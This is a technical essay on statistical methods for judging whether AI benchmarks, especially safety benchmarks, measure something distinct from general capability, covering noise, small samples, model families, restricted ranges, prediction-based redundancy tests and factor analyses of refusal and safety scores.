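Split halves from a single run miss some of the noise, because a model may answer the same question differently on another run. Sida Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, this variation usually adds more noise to the comparison than the choice of questions does. Averaging several runs reduces this noise. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, report that scores from repeated evaluations often vary more than the standard formula for independent right-or-wrong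 answers predicts, especially in agentic settings.

Using a language model to grade a benchmark can add further error, because the grader may score one model's style too highly. This bias affects every question, so adding questions doesn't average it out. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) shows that using a single grader therefore limits reliability, however much data is collected. Using several graders helps. When two benchmarks share a grader, the same bias can also raise their correlation. The attenuation formula doesn't account for this because it assumes that the two tests' errors are unrelated.

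Dividing an observed correlation by the square root in the attenuation formula gives an estimate of the true correlation. In the example above, 0.55 / 0.62 is roughly 0.9. Psychologists disagree about what the corrected figure means. *Does IQ Really Predict Job Performance?* recounts that Schmidt and Hunter treat it as the correlation between the underlying constructs. Borsboom and Mellenbergh object that this assumes the tests measure those constructs, which is the point in dispute. The objection also applies to AI benchmarks. Correcting for noise can show that an "honesty" score is nearly redundant with capability, but not that it measures honesty.

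Noise in a control variable, by contrast, can inflate a partial correlation, as with the creativity factor. Westfall and Yarkoni illustrate this with 120 simulated days on which hot weather increases both ice cream sales and swimming pool deaths. Sales and deaths had a correlation of 0.49. This fell to −0.02 after controlling for the recorded temperature, but only to 0.33 after controlling for people's ratings of the heat, which had a reliability of 0.4. In 10,000 repeats of the simulation, the correlation was still statistically significant 92% of the time after controlling for the noisy ratings.

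### Small panels

Suppose a benchmark correlates 0.4 with capability across 26 models. To find the range of true correlations compatible with that result, statisticians usually convert r to a scale on which its error is roughly constant:

$$z = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r}, \qquad \text{95% interval: } z \pm \frac{1.96}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

If the correlation between a benchmark and general capability is 0.4 across 26 models, its 95% confidence interval, calculated with Fisher's z-transformation, runs from 0.01 to 0.68. The benchmark might have almost nothing to do with capability or might track it closely. The interval would be slightly wider for a rank correlation. With 100 models and the same correlation, it would run from 0.22 to 0.55.

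An observed correlation of 0.82 across 26 models has a confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.92, so sampling error is unlikely to overturn the strongest results in the 2024 study by Ren and colleagues. It is a greater concern for benchmarks near the study's cut-off of 0.40.

With fewer models, chance alone can produce an apparent finding. Wang and colleagues first compared AgentHarm with R-Judge on seven models and saw an apparent trade-off. Models that completed less of the harmful tasks were worse at recognising harmless agent behaviour, with a rank correlation of −0.64. With 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from those 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Their 0.16 correlation between R-Judge's harmless-record score and academic knowledge, mentioned earlier, had been 0.85 with only nine models.

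Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, recommend at least ten models, chosen at random from the full range available. Ten is too few to show that a benchmark is distinct, because an observed correlation of 0.4 would have a 95% confidence interval of −0.31 to 0.82. *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (2026) points out that even with fifteen models, the standard error is about 0.27 when the true correlation is zero. Unrelated benchmarks would therefore show a correlation above 0.3 or below −0.3 about a quarter of the time.

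A statistically insignificant correlation with general capability is weak evidence that a benchmark is distinct. Wang and colleagues calculate that a study of 18 models has at least an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if the true value is about 0.62 or higher. To argue that a benchmark is distinct, its designer needs a confidence interval for the correlation with a low upper end.

### Models from the same developer

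These intervals assume that the models are independent, but models from the same family are not, and Ren and colleagues' 26 chat models came from only eight families. If all the models in a family were identical, the study would have only eight independent cases, and the interval around 0.4 would stretch from −0.42 to 0.86. The true uncertainty is somewhere between that interval and the ordinary one.

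Large leaderboards also contain near-copies of the same model. Ilić and Gignac removed these before their analysis, but Kearns dropped only models with missing results, so his 4,395 models probably provide much less evidence than 4,395 independent models would.

Desai and colleagues deal with this by resampling whole families, a method called a cluster bootstrap. Their 53 models belonged to 31 families. They drew 31 families at random, allowing repeats, took all the models in each, and recomputed the correlation. They repeated this thousands of times and used the middle 95% of the results as the interval.

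Treating models as independent can give a much narrower interval than resampling developers. Wang and colleagues found a partial correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a jailbreak test across 19 models from eight developers, holding capability constant. Treating the models as independent would give an interval of about 0.39 to 0.89, while resampling the developers gave 0.17 to 0.97. With so few developers, even that interval is rough, so it's worth also recalculating the correlation with each developer left out in turn. When Wang and colleagues did this for the near-zero correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm, it ranged from −0.22 to +0.39.

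Families can also hide a relationship that runs the other way inside each of them. Here are nine invented models:

| Developer | Capability scores | Safety scores |
|---|---|---|
| A | 40, 50, 60 | 50, 45, 40 |
| B | 50, 60, 70 | 65, 60, 55 |
| C | 60, 70, 80 | 80, 75, 70 |

Across all nine models, capability and safety have a Pearson correlation of 0.45. Within each developer's models, the correlation is −1. Developer C might have more money for both capability and safety, while scaling up makes each developer's models less safe.

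The remedy is to compute the correlation within each model family as well as across all of them. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) does this in a study of how models handle different languages. Most developers release too few models for this to work well. In Wang and colleagues' data, six developers had at least four models each. The correlation between capability and safety was positive for some developers and negative for others. It averaged −0.14 for avoiding blackmail and leaks and +0.26 for resisting jailbreaks. With so few models per developer, much of that variation could be due to chance.

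### Ceilings and narrow ranges

A test can't rank models if nearly all of them pass it. *JevBench* (2026), a test of whether models' probability judgements are coherent, compared its short and full versions on 21 models and found a rank correlation of 0.98 between the overall scores. On one of the five parts, the correlation was 0.84, which the paper attributes to ties, since most of the models scored 100.

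Wang and colleagues first ran their jailbreak test with one role-play prompt, and half of the 22 models hit the ceiling by refusing every request. When they averaged over three prompts, no model had a perfect score, and the test's partial correlation with AgentHarm rose from 0.50 to 0.72. Similarly, a safety benchmark that looks distinct from capability while most models score near 100% may start to track capability once someone adds harder questions.

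Testing only similar models has much the same effect. Suppose a safety benchmark correlates r with capability across all models, and a researcher tests a group whose capability scores have only a fraction u of the full standard deviation. If the relationship is a straight line with even scatter around it, the correlation in the group will be

$$r_{\text{group}} = \frac{u\,r}{\sqrt{1 - r^2 + u^2 r^2}}$$

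If a benchmark's correlation with general capability is 0.8 across the full range of models, it falls to 0.55 in a group with half the spread in capability and to 0.32 in one with a quarter of it. A designer could therefore make a benchmark that mostly measures general capability look distinct by testing it only on the latest models. Someone who wanted to show that two benchmarks agree could include some very weak models to raise the correlation.

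Both numbers are correct, since each describes a different set of models. Perlitz and colleagues found that benchmarks that rank a wide range of models similarly often rank the best ones differently, and that the order of the top three almost never matches. They recommend reporting agreement for groups of, say, 5, 10 and 20 neighbouring models.

Instead of using fixed cut-offs for high and low correlations, a researcher can check how strongly other benchmarks correlate with the same reference on comparable models. For a safety benchmark, the useful comparison is with ordinary capability benchmarks, each removed from the capability score before its own correlation is calculated. If the capability benchmarks correlate with the score at about 0.8 and the safety benchmark at 0.45 on the same models, a narrow range of capability among those models can't easily explain the gap, because it would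 lower all the correlations. Poor reliability in the safety benchmark could still explain it.

### What a benchmark author should report

An adequate report could be quite short. For an invented benchmark, it might read:

> We tested 40 models from 14 developers. The rank correlation with general capability was 0.45 (95% interval 0.15 to 0.68, resampling developers), or 0.38 after adjusting for release date. Capability benchmarks left out of the composite capability score correlated with it at 0.74 to 0.86 on the same models. Over three runs, our scores had a reliability of 0.90 and the capability score had a reliability of 0.97. Among the ten most capable models, the correlation was 0.20. Two models scored above 95%.

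Correcting the 0.45 correlation for noise raises it only to 0.48, so noise does not explain why this benchmark looks distinct. The interval also stays below the range for capability benchmarks. The 0.20 correlation is too imprecise to add much, though readers comparing leading models would want to see it.

*Gold vs. Translation* (2026), a study of translated benchmarks, comes close to this standard. It reports partial correlations with intervals, controlling for model size and scores on a reading test, and repeats its main analysis leaving out each of 17 model families in turn. The results for two of its seven benchmark pairs depended on which models were included.

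Authors should also publish the table of scores, with each model's developer, release date and, where known, size. Desai and colleagues released each model's outputs and scores on individual questions, so other researchers can estimate reliability or try a different capability score without paying to run 53 models again.

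## Predicting a held-out benchmark from the others

A new benchmark can correlate only modestly with general capability and still add no information beyond the benchmarks already in use. A capability score combines mathematics, coding and other skills in fixed proportions, and the new benchmark may just depend on a different mix of them. A stricter check is to predict models' scores on the new benchmark from their scores on all the others, with the weight on each benchmark fitted to the data.

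Suppose a suite has a mathematics score and a coding score that correlate at 0.5. A new benchmark, T, correlates at 0.9 with coding and 0.45 with mathematics. The average of the two scores accounts for 61% of the variance in T. A regression that weights them separately accounts for 81% and puts all the weight on coding. T looks like a noisy coding test, and comparing it only with the average would understate how much it overlaps with the suite.

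With real data, the analyst sets T aside and summarises the remaining benchmarks, either as one index per model or as several factor scores. The analyst then divides the models into, say, five groups, fits a formula linking the summary to T on four of them, and predicts T for the fifth. Doing this for each group gives every model a prediction from a formula fitted without its own T score. The analyst also has to re-estimate the factors each time without the left-out group, because otherwise information about those models leaks into the predictions. Repeating the whole procedure with each benchmark as the target is called leave-one-benchmark-out prediction.

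Researchers usually measure the error on standardised scores. Predicting the average score for every model then gives a mean squared error of 1, so an error of 0.19 means the formula accounts for 81% of the variance.

### Predicting agents' scores from ordinary tests

Much of this work builds on *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, by Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto. They ran PCA on 77 base models' scores on standard benchmarks and kept three components, which captured about 97% of the variance. They then fitted an S-shaped curve that turns a model's positions on the components, $S_1$ to $S_3$, into a score on some other task:

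$$\text{score} = \sigma(\beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha)$$

In one case, researchers predicted chat models' scores on AgentBench and AgentBoard, two tests of AI agents, from seven benchmarks with no agentic tasks. They fitted the curve on weaker models and held back the top tenth (GPT-4 and Claude 2 on AgentBench, GPT-4 alone on AgentBoard). The predictions were close to the actual scores, even though the held-back models scored well above all the others.

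That suggests the agent benchmarks measured little about these models that ordinary tests had not, but one or two held-back models are weak evidence. For a harder test, the researchers published their fitted curves in May 2024 for tasks such as unscrambling words, and the curves still predicted well for models released over the following months, including Llama 3.1 405B. One input to this "capability" space was TruthfulQA, which Ren and colleagues count as a safety benchmark.

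Zeng and Papailiopoulos later hid known scores in their table of public results and tested how many factors predicted them best. Two factors gave the lowest error. On their preferred scale, two also worked best for predicting the scores of the 17 newest models from older models and some of each new model's own scores. The first factor tracked overall strength. The second contrasted performance on coding and long documents with performance on agentic search and competition mathematics, so a single index leaves out information that helps prediction.

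### Benchmarks of professional work

Some recent benchmarks are meant to measure economically useful work, which may or may not differ from general test performance. *Economic Evaluations of Language Models* (Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2026) introduced EconEvals, a suite that relies largely on language models to write realistic work requests for US occupations. For 43 occupations, the paper compared ten models' EconEvals scores with their scores on GDPval, a much more expensive OpenAI benchmark with tasks from working professionals. The average rank correlation was 0.67. EconEvals matched or beat generic capability benchmarks in most comparisons, and seven of nine were statistically significant.

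However, the comparison used each generic benchmark on its own, so a combination of them might have predicted GDPval better. With ten models, a correlation of 0.67 for a single occupation would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.07 to 0.91.

Wan and colleagues also built tests for particular work activities as well as whole occupations, and the activity results raise a doubt about what the synthetic tests measure. Synthetic tests of different activities correlated 0.86 on average, but synthetic tests correlated only 0.67 with tests of the same activity made from real users' requests. Noise in the real requests could explain some of the gap. If noise isn't the reason, sharing a method makes two tests' results more alike than sharing an activity does, which is the problem Campbell and Fiske warned about.

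Zhu used a stronger rival, an index built from a whole suite. The data came from the Artificial Analysis leaderboard on 6 July 2026. Of 548 model configurations, 421 had enough scores to keep, but the main results rest on the 96 with scores on all twelve benchmarks. Zhu classed four benchmarks as economic:

- GDPval
- Terminal-Bench v2.1, which sets tasks on a computer's command line
- τ³-Banking, which covers multi-step banking work
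- τ²-Bench, in which an agent uses tools while talking to a simulated customer

The other eight cover academic knowledge, scientific problems and coding, long documents and instruction following.

Zhu fixed four hypotheses, with numerical pass marks, before looking at the data. File records date the plan to 59 minutes before the data capture, but Zhu deposited it publicly only afterwards, so the records are weaker evidence than advance registration. Zhu also reported that two of the hypotheses failed, which adds some credibility.

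The hypothesis of a dominant first factor passed. In a three-factor solution, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance (the variance that the factors explain). Subtracting each benchmark's linear trend over release date lowered that share to 59.6%. The drop of 14.9 points just missed the 15-point pass mark, which Zhu admits came from misreading Kearns. The 95% interval for the drop runs from −5.3 to 32.7 points, so missing the mark by 0.1 points means very little. Keeping one row per base model shrank the sample only from 96 to 89, but it raised the first factor's share to 90.2% and the drop to 24.1 points. The data support a large first factor related to release date, but they don't establish its size precisely.

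The economic benchmarks failed the structural test because parallel analysis kept only one factor. When Zhu extracted three anyway, all four economic benchmarks loaded most heavily on the same one, with loadings from 0.50 to 1.01. But "economic" is a doubtful name for that factor, because Terminal-Bench Hard, which Zhu had classed as scientific coding, also had a loading of 0.82 on it, and a knowledge test that penalises made-up answers had a loading of 0.69.

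### How much several factors improved the prediction

Zhu then predicted each economic benchmark from the other eleven benchmarks. Each row of the table gives the average result across the four economic benchmarks, using the best of four fitting methods for that row. The error is the root mean squared error on standardised scores.

| Information used | Error | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|
| Release timing and model scale | 0.741 | 45.9% |
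| Mean of the other benchmarks | 0.474 | 77.1% |
| First factor only | 0.950 | 11.0% |
| Three factors | 0.433 | 80.8% |
| Three factors plus facts about the model | 0.438 | 80.0% |

Using three factors instead of the mean index lowered the mean squared error by 0.037 (95% interval 0.019 to 0.055). The improvement was clear for GDPval, Terminal-Bench and τ³-Banking, but the interval for τ²-Bench included zero. The overall improvement was almost the same with one row per base model. It was 0.021 with two factors and 0.059 with five, so the improvement didn't depend on choosing three.

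Zhu's paper describes the single-index baseline inconsistently. The methods text uses the first factor, but the results table and appendices use the mean index. The published gain of 0.037 was calculated with the mean index (0.474² − 0.433²). The same calculation with the first factor gives 0.715.

A plain mean explains 77% of the variance, so a measure of general capability should explain more than 11%. The low figure likely comes from how Zhu computed the factor scores. The weights leave out the correlations between factors, so each score probably reflects mostly what its factor doesn't share with the other two.

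The mean isn't the best single index. Even if all the benchmarks measured one capability, some would measure it better than others and deserve more weight. Suppose eleven benchmarks depend on one capability, six with loadings of 0.95 and five with loadings of 0.75, and the target has a loading of 0.90. The plain mean explains 78.6% of the target's variance and the best-weighted index explains 79.7%. Better weights could therefore produce a gain of about 0.01 without any second capability. A working first-factor baseline would have shown how much of Zhu's 0.037 gain came from better weighting.

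The gain also depended on the fitting method. The plan didn't specify one, and Zhu reported the main result with ridge regression, a linear method that shrinks its weights towards zero to avoid overfitting. Elastic net, a similar method, gave a gain of 0.036. Two methods based on decision trees reversed the result, with losses of 0.23 and 0.18. These losses probably reflect a weakness of the tree methods, which predicted much less accurately than ridge regression from the same three factor scores. That is unsurprising with only 96 models. Still, a researcher who had committed to tree methods in advance would have reported the opposite conclusion.

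Using several factors instead of one also improved predictions of the eight non-economic benchmarks, by an average of 0.048. Zhu concludes that a single index misses structure shared across the whole suite, including the economic benchmarks. This fits the second factor that Zeng and Papailiopoulos found and is a reason to publish separate scores alongside an overall index, but it isn't evidence that economic benchmarks are special.

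### Zhu's protocol for new benchmarks

Zhu turns the two tests into a protocol for anyone building a benchmark. It needs only a table of scores and the models' release dates.

1. Subtract the trend over release date from every benchmark, fit a factor model that lets the factors correlate, and check whether the new benchmark separates from the general factor.
2. Predict the new benchmark from several factors of the others, re-estimating the factors for each left-out group of models. Check whether this beats the mean index, with an interval that excludes zero.

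According to Zhu, a benchmark adds a construct if it passes both steps. If it passes only the second, it shares structure with the suite beyond general capability, and if it passes neither, it is "re-measuring the progress trend".

The second step can give the wrong answer in both directions. Benchmark T, the noisy coding test, would pass it easily. The average of the mathematics and coding scores explains 61% of T's variance, and the two scores used separately explain 81%, so the gain is 0.20, about five times Zhu's. If T contained no noise, the coding score would predict it perfectly and the gain would be even larger, although running T would add no information.

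An honesty test unrelated to mathematics or coding would fail this step, because neither the average nor the separate scores can predict it and the gain is therefore zero. As the suite's only honesty test, it would probably fail the first step too. The protocol would then class the most distinctive benchmark in the suite as another measure of progress. Zhu partly anticipates this, and says that a benchmark for a construct the suite doesn't yet represent needs an outside criterion instead. But the builder is still trying to find out whether the suite already represents the construct.

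The gain shows only that the other benchmarks contain more than one dimension relevant to the target. Any new information in the target must be in the part they don't predict.

### The reliable part of the prediction error

Prediction error is a mixture of new information and noise. If the other benchmarks explain a share $R^2$ of the target's variance, and the target's reliability is rel, the error splits into two parts:

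$$1 - R^2 = (\text{rel} - R^2) + (1 - \text{rel})$$

The last term is noise. The term before it, rel − $R^2$, is the consistent variation that the other benchmarks didn't predict. If T has a reliability of 0.81, this term is zero. For an honesty test with the same reliability and no relation to the rest of the suite, it is 0.81.

Educational testers face the same problem when deciding whether to report subscores, such as a separate algebra mark within a mathematics exam. NCME's *Module 38 Subscores III Predicting Subscore Value* (2025) says a subscore must be reliable and contain information not available from the rest of the test. Haberman (2008), in *When Can Subscores Have Value?*, proposed a check based on mean squared error. *The Use of Subscores in Higher Education* explains that, under this method, a subscore is worth using only if it estimates the student's true subscore (the score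 without measurement error) better than the total score does.

The same comparison works for benchmarks. A benchmark's own score explains a share rel of the variance in models' true scores, while the prediction from other benchmarks explains $R^2$/rel, assuming that their errors are unrelated. In Zhu's data, three factors explained 80.8% of the variance in an average economic benchmark. Zhu didn't measure reliability, so here are two possible values:

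| Reliability of the benchmark | Reliable but unpredicted variance | True score explained by running the benchmark | True score explained by predicting it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 14% | 95% | 85% |
| 0.85 | 4% | 85% | 95% |

If a benchmark's reliability is below about 0.90, predicting a model's score would be more accurate than running the benchmark once, and combining the two would be slightly better than either. Zhu's gain of 0.037 is the same in both rows, so we can't use it to distinguish a benchmark with a fair amount of new information from one with very little.

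Reliability also limits how useful the new information can be. Haberman showed in *Subscores and Validity* (2008) that a subscore's incremental validity can't exceed the reliability of the part of it that the total score doesn't predict. For a benchmark, that reliability is (rel − $R^2$)/(1 − $R^2$), or 0.74 in the first row and 0.22 in the second. These are upper limits, and the benchmark may not improve predictions of an outside outcome at all.

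A poor prediction formula makes a benchmark look more distinctive than it is, so the part of its scores left unpredicted is only an upper limit on the new information it provides. Zeng and Papailiopoulos gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models and had it predict hidden scores. The median error was 4.70 points with model and benchmark names removed, and 3.50 points with the names visible. Some of that improvement may have come from remembered leaderboard results, but it shows that the hidden scores were more predictable than they appeared from the other scores alone.

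*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), which presents a collection of tasks for AI agents, looks at prediction error directly, treating benchmarks with low error as redundant and those with high error as having a unique signal. This is closer to the right idea than Zhu's gain, but a noisy benchmark would still look unique, and so might one on which models' scores vary widely. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1. One benchmark has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the others explain 90% of its variance, so its typical error is 0.08. A second benchmark has a standard deviation of 0.05, and the others explain only 20% of its variance, but its typical error is 0.04. Ranking by raw error would make the first benchmark look more distinctive, although it is the more redundant of the two. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found larger errors on benchmarks with a wider spread of scores.

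A predictable benchmark may still be worth running. Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that running it can show where a model fails or whether the model has seen the test data. Predictions from other benchmarks are also most likely to be wrong for an unusual model.

The answer also depends on which benchmarks are used as predictors. Zhu predicted GDPval partly from the other three economic benchmarks, so the results don't show what the economic group adds as a whole. Zhu calls withholding the entire group the sharper test, but did not run it. For a new safety benchmark, the prediction is worth making twice, once from capability benchmarks alone and once with other safety benchmarks included. Suppose an honesty test has a reliability of 0.90, capability benchmarks explain 40% of its variance, and adding other safety benchmarks raises this to 85%. Then 50% of the variance is reliable and not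 explained by the capability benchmarks, but only 5% is new to someone who already runs the other safety tests.

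## Whether safety benchmarks agree with each other

Scores on other safety benchmarks can help predict scores on a new one only if the benchmarks have something in common. "Safety" covers refusing to help criminals, keeping secrets, avoiding prejudice and telling the truth, and a model may do well on one and badly on another. A benchmark can therefore measure something other than general capability without measuring a general property of safety.

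### Sorting 56 benchmarks by concept

The broadest evidence comes from Desai and colleagues, who examined 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. They labelled each benchmark with an "assigned concept" based on how its own paper described what it measured, and gave similar descriptions the same label. Where HELM had already categorised a benchmark, they used HELM's category. For example, they assigned "safety detection" to both a benchmark of "safety discrimination capabilities" and one described as a "content safety dataset".

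This gave four capability concepts (reasoning, knowledge, comprehension and summarisation) and seven safety concepts (refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, ethics, privacy, bias and unsafe behaviour). Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests. Some of the groups are loose. For example, "unsafe behaviour" combines WMDP's questions about hazardous knowledge with a sycophancy test, and there is little reason to expect their results to agree.

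Desai and colleagues dropped eight benchmarks before comparing rankings. The best model was barely ahead of the median one on four of them, and scores on the rest depended too much on the format of the answer. The instructions for one of the latter, bAbI, called for single-word answers, although 52 of its 1,000 questions needed two words. On those questions, 47 of the 53 models scored zero.

### How well the rankings agree

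For the remaining 48 benchmarks, Desai and colleagues computed the rank correlation between every pair and averaged the results within each concept. The average was 0.29 higher for capability concepts than for safety concepts. Correlations were often near or below zero between refusal benchmarks, between bias benchmarks, and between safety detection benchmarks. The gap between capability and safety concepts was 0.21 among models released before October 2024 and 0.38 among later ones, so old, weak models don't explain it.

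Capability benchmarks correlated with each other whatever their labels. When summarisation was excluded, two benchmarks of the same capability correlated no more strongly than two of different capabilities. "Reasoning" and "knowledge" may therefore be two names for the same thing (a jangle), at least as these benchmarks measure them.

Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with capability benchmarks than with benchmarks of other safety concepts. This finding comes closest to showing safetywashing, but the average difference was only 0.04, ignoring signs. Measurement noise alone could produce a difference that small. Suppose every pair of benchmarks has a true correlation of 0.5, and reliability is 0.7 for safety benchmarks and 0.9 for capability benchmarks. The observed correlation would be 0.35 between two safety benchmarks and 0.40 between a safety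 benchmark and a capability benchmark. The result is better evidence that safety benchmarks have little in common than that they are capability tests.

Refusal and over-refusal benchmarks had an average correlation of −0.42, with both scored so that higher is better. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones. Researchers created over-refusal benchmarks to catch the excessive caution that refusal benchmarks reward, so we would hope to see a negative correlation.

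Some of the disagreement comes from how the benchmarks are built. If bias benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias, two gender tests from different benchmarks should agree more than a gender test and a race test from the same benchmark. Desai and colleagues found that the tests from the same benchmark agreed more, with an average correlation 0.72 higher. This is an extreme case of the shared-method problem that Campbell and Fiske described.

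They also report that two benchmarks graded by language models tend to agree, and that sharing this grading format predicts agreement better than measuring the same concept does. This result is harder to interpret because, of the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks compared, only refusal benchmarks were graded by language models. The one refusal benchmark in another format, a multiple-choice test, did group with the other multiple-choice tests, but it's hard to separate the effect of the grader from the effect of measuring refusal with a single benchmark.

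### Testing the agreement question by question

Two benchmarks can rank AI models similarly even if the models succeed and fail on their questions for different reasons. Desai and colleagues therefore ran a second test on the 37 benchmarks that mark each answer as either right or wrong. For each pair of benchmarks, they hid 20% of the answers and fitted two IRT models to the rest, one that gave each AI model a single trait for both benchmarks and one that gave it a separate trait for each.

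They then used AUC to compare how well the two versions predicted the hidden answers. AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen incorrect one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

| Pairs of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate traits |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
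| Ethics and capability | 0.012 |
| Unsafe behaviour and capability | 0.016 |
| Both refusal | 0.021 |
| Both over-refusal | 0.010 |
| Refusal and over-refusal | 0.062 |

Using separate traits helped more for safety concepts than for capability concepts, which is consistent with the rankings. A single trait accounted for scores on an ethics benchmark and a capability benchmark about as well as it did for scores on two capability benchmarks.

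The gain of 0.062 for refusal and over-refusal shows that the two scores differ, but not that they depend on different traits. In this test, a single trait can only push both scores in the same direction. If strictness raises one score and lowers the other, the shared version will fail even though one trait explains both. Desai and colleagues reversed the privacy and unsafe-behaviour scores for this reason when comparing them with capability, but they don't mention reversing the over-refusal score.

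For three pairs, the rankings suggested that the benchmarks overlap, while the individual answers suggested that they measure separate traits. CALM, a bias benchmark, had a correlation of 0.57 with a reasoning test that involves matching database records, yet modeling separate traits improved prediction by 0.063. A multiple-choice refusal test had correlations of about 0.5 with two reasoning tests, and separate traits improved prediction by 0.035 and 0.030. Desai and colleagues treat neither method as decisive. The results may conflict less than they seem to, since a correlation of 0.57 leaves about two-thirds of the variance unexplained, and a second trait could account for some of it.

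They also caution that weak agreement doesn't mean the benchmarks are badly made, because many safety concepts may have several dimensions, and what counts as safe can depend on the task, the user and the standard applied. In their IRT models, they assume that each benchmark measures one trait, which may be false for some benchmarks.

### Three factors in eight safety benchmarks

Factor analysis can show which safety benchmarks belong together without anyone labelling them first. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models on eight benchmarks. They used IRT to estimate each model's ability on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis with an oblique rotation on the 134 models with complete scores.

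One factor explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They settled on three:

| Benchmark | What it rewards | Grading | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Fine-tuned language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests in unusual styles | Language model | Refusal strictness |
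| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness (reversed) |
| TruthfulQA | Truthful answers | Similarity score | Truthfulness |
| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Text matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling health requests safely | Text matching | Contextual harm |

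Refusal strictness is the clearest of the three. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 with each other, and both correlated negatively with OR-Bench-Hard (between −0.67 and −0.77). A model could score higher on the first two and lower on the third by refusing more requests of every kind. Strictness was almost unrelated to truthfulness (0.01) but correlated at 0.65 with contextual harm.

The other two factors are less secure, because each rests on two benchmarks. Do-Not-Answer rewards refusals, so it is odd that it shares a factor with TruthfulQA. AdvBench consists of direct harmful requests, so "contextual harm" is a strange name for what it measures. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are the only benchmarks in the suite that grade replies by text matching, so their factor may partly reflect the grading method. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say the factor names summarise the loadings and are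 not validated constructs.

The third factor is also uncertain. One version of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two. When all the questions were fitted at once, two dimensions scored best on a criterion that penalises complexity, although a third still improved predictions for AI models left out of the fit. The paper's firm conclusion is that there are at least two factors.

Tests of AI agents seem to agree even less. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) compared twelve recent models on four benchmarks and found a Kendall's W of 0.10, on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. With four benchmarks, that is an average rank correlation of about −0.2, which is compatible with no relationship. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 were among the safest models on AgentHarm, but every attack on them succeeded on another benchmark, AgentDojo.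 A result that extreme could come from a fault in the test rather than from the models. Wang and colleagues similarly found no factor that passed a rank-based parallel analysis of agent-safety and capability scores, though with only 18 models they could easily have missed a real one.

### One dimension inside a refusal benchmark

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, reached an apparently opposite conclusion, that safety is mainly one-dimensional. They used MultiJail, which has 315 harmful prompts in ten languages and covers 18 kinds of harm, from theft to self-harm. The first eigenvalue was 7.37 times the second, well above the ratio of 3 they required. Models that refused one kind of harmful request generally refused the others. On a second benchmark, XSafety, the ratio was 3.31, which they call borderline.

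The evidence comes from only 16 base models. Each was run at up to four randomness settings, giving 61 configurations, but a model behaved almost identically at every setting. Two Grok models without step-by-step reasoning were much less safe than most of the others. Their eight configurations gave unsafe replies to 35% of the English prompts, while every Claude and DeepSeek configuration stayed below 5% across all languages. A few models that do badly on every kind of harm can make all the categories correlate, much as two InstructGPT models shaped the reasoning factor in Burnell and colleagues' analysis.

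Even a benchmark made up only of refusal prompts can have more than one dimension. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM Safety, a public safety leaderboard. Four of its datasets could plausibly measure refusal of harmful requests, but the average pass rate on three of them was 92% to 94%, which left little to analyse. The fourth was HarmBench, with results for 81 models.

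HarmBench contains 199 direct requests, 99 requests set in a longer context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Stewart and colleagues hid a fifth of the results and tried to predict them. The best one-dimensional model gave the actual outcome a typical probability of 72%, and a model with a separate dimension for each type of request gave it 77%. (Both figures are geometric means calculated from the paper's prediction errors.) Direct and contextual requests correlated at 0.79, while copyright requests correlated less with both, at 0.45 and 0.60. An AI model's success at reproducing a copyrighted text depends largely on whether it memorised the text in training, which has little to do with its willingness to refuse.

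With the copyright requests removed, a second dimension still raised the typical probability, but only from about 75% to 76%. Most of what remained behaved like a single refusal trait.

### Why one, three and seven can all be right

Zhang and colleagues analysed MultiJail prompts, which shared a purpose, a grader and a rule that refusing is safe. MultiJail didn't reward models for answering harmless questions or telling the truth, so the analysis could not detect those traits. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 rate the 315 prompts, it rated 45 as benign or mostly harmless, yet refusing those still counted as safe. MultiJail therefore probably measures something close to refusal strictness, one of the three dimensions that Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found.

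Desai and colleagues cover an even wider range, including benchmarks of bias, privacy and ethics. Their seven concepts are labels, and the data don't show seven separate traits. For example, refusal and over-refusal, two of the seven, could be opposite ends of one factor.

The criteria also differed. Zhang and colleagues tested whether the first dimension was much larger than the second, while Stewart and colleagues tested whether further dimensions improved predictions at all. A benchmark can easily have one dominant dimension and smaller ones that still improve predictions. Zhang and colleagues found a trace of this extra structure in MultiJail. After they accounted for the main trait, errors were slightly correlated between prompts about the same kind of harm (0.027, compared with 0.004 for prompts about different kinds).

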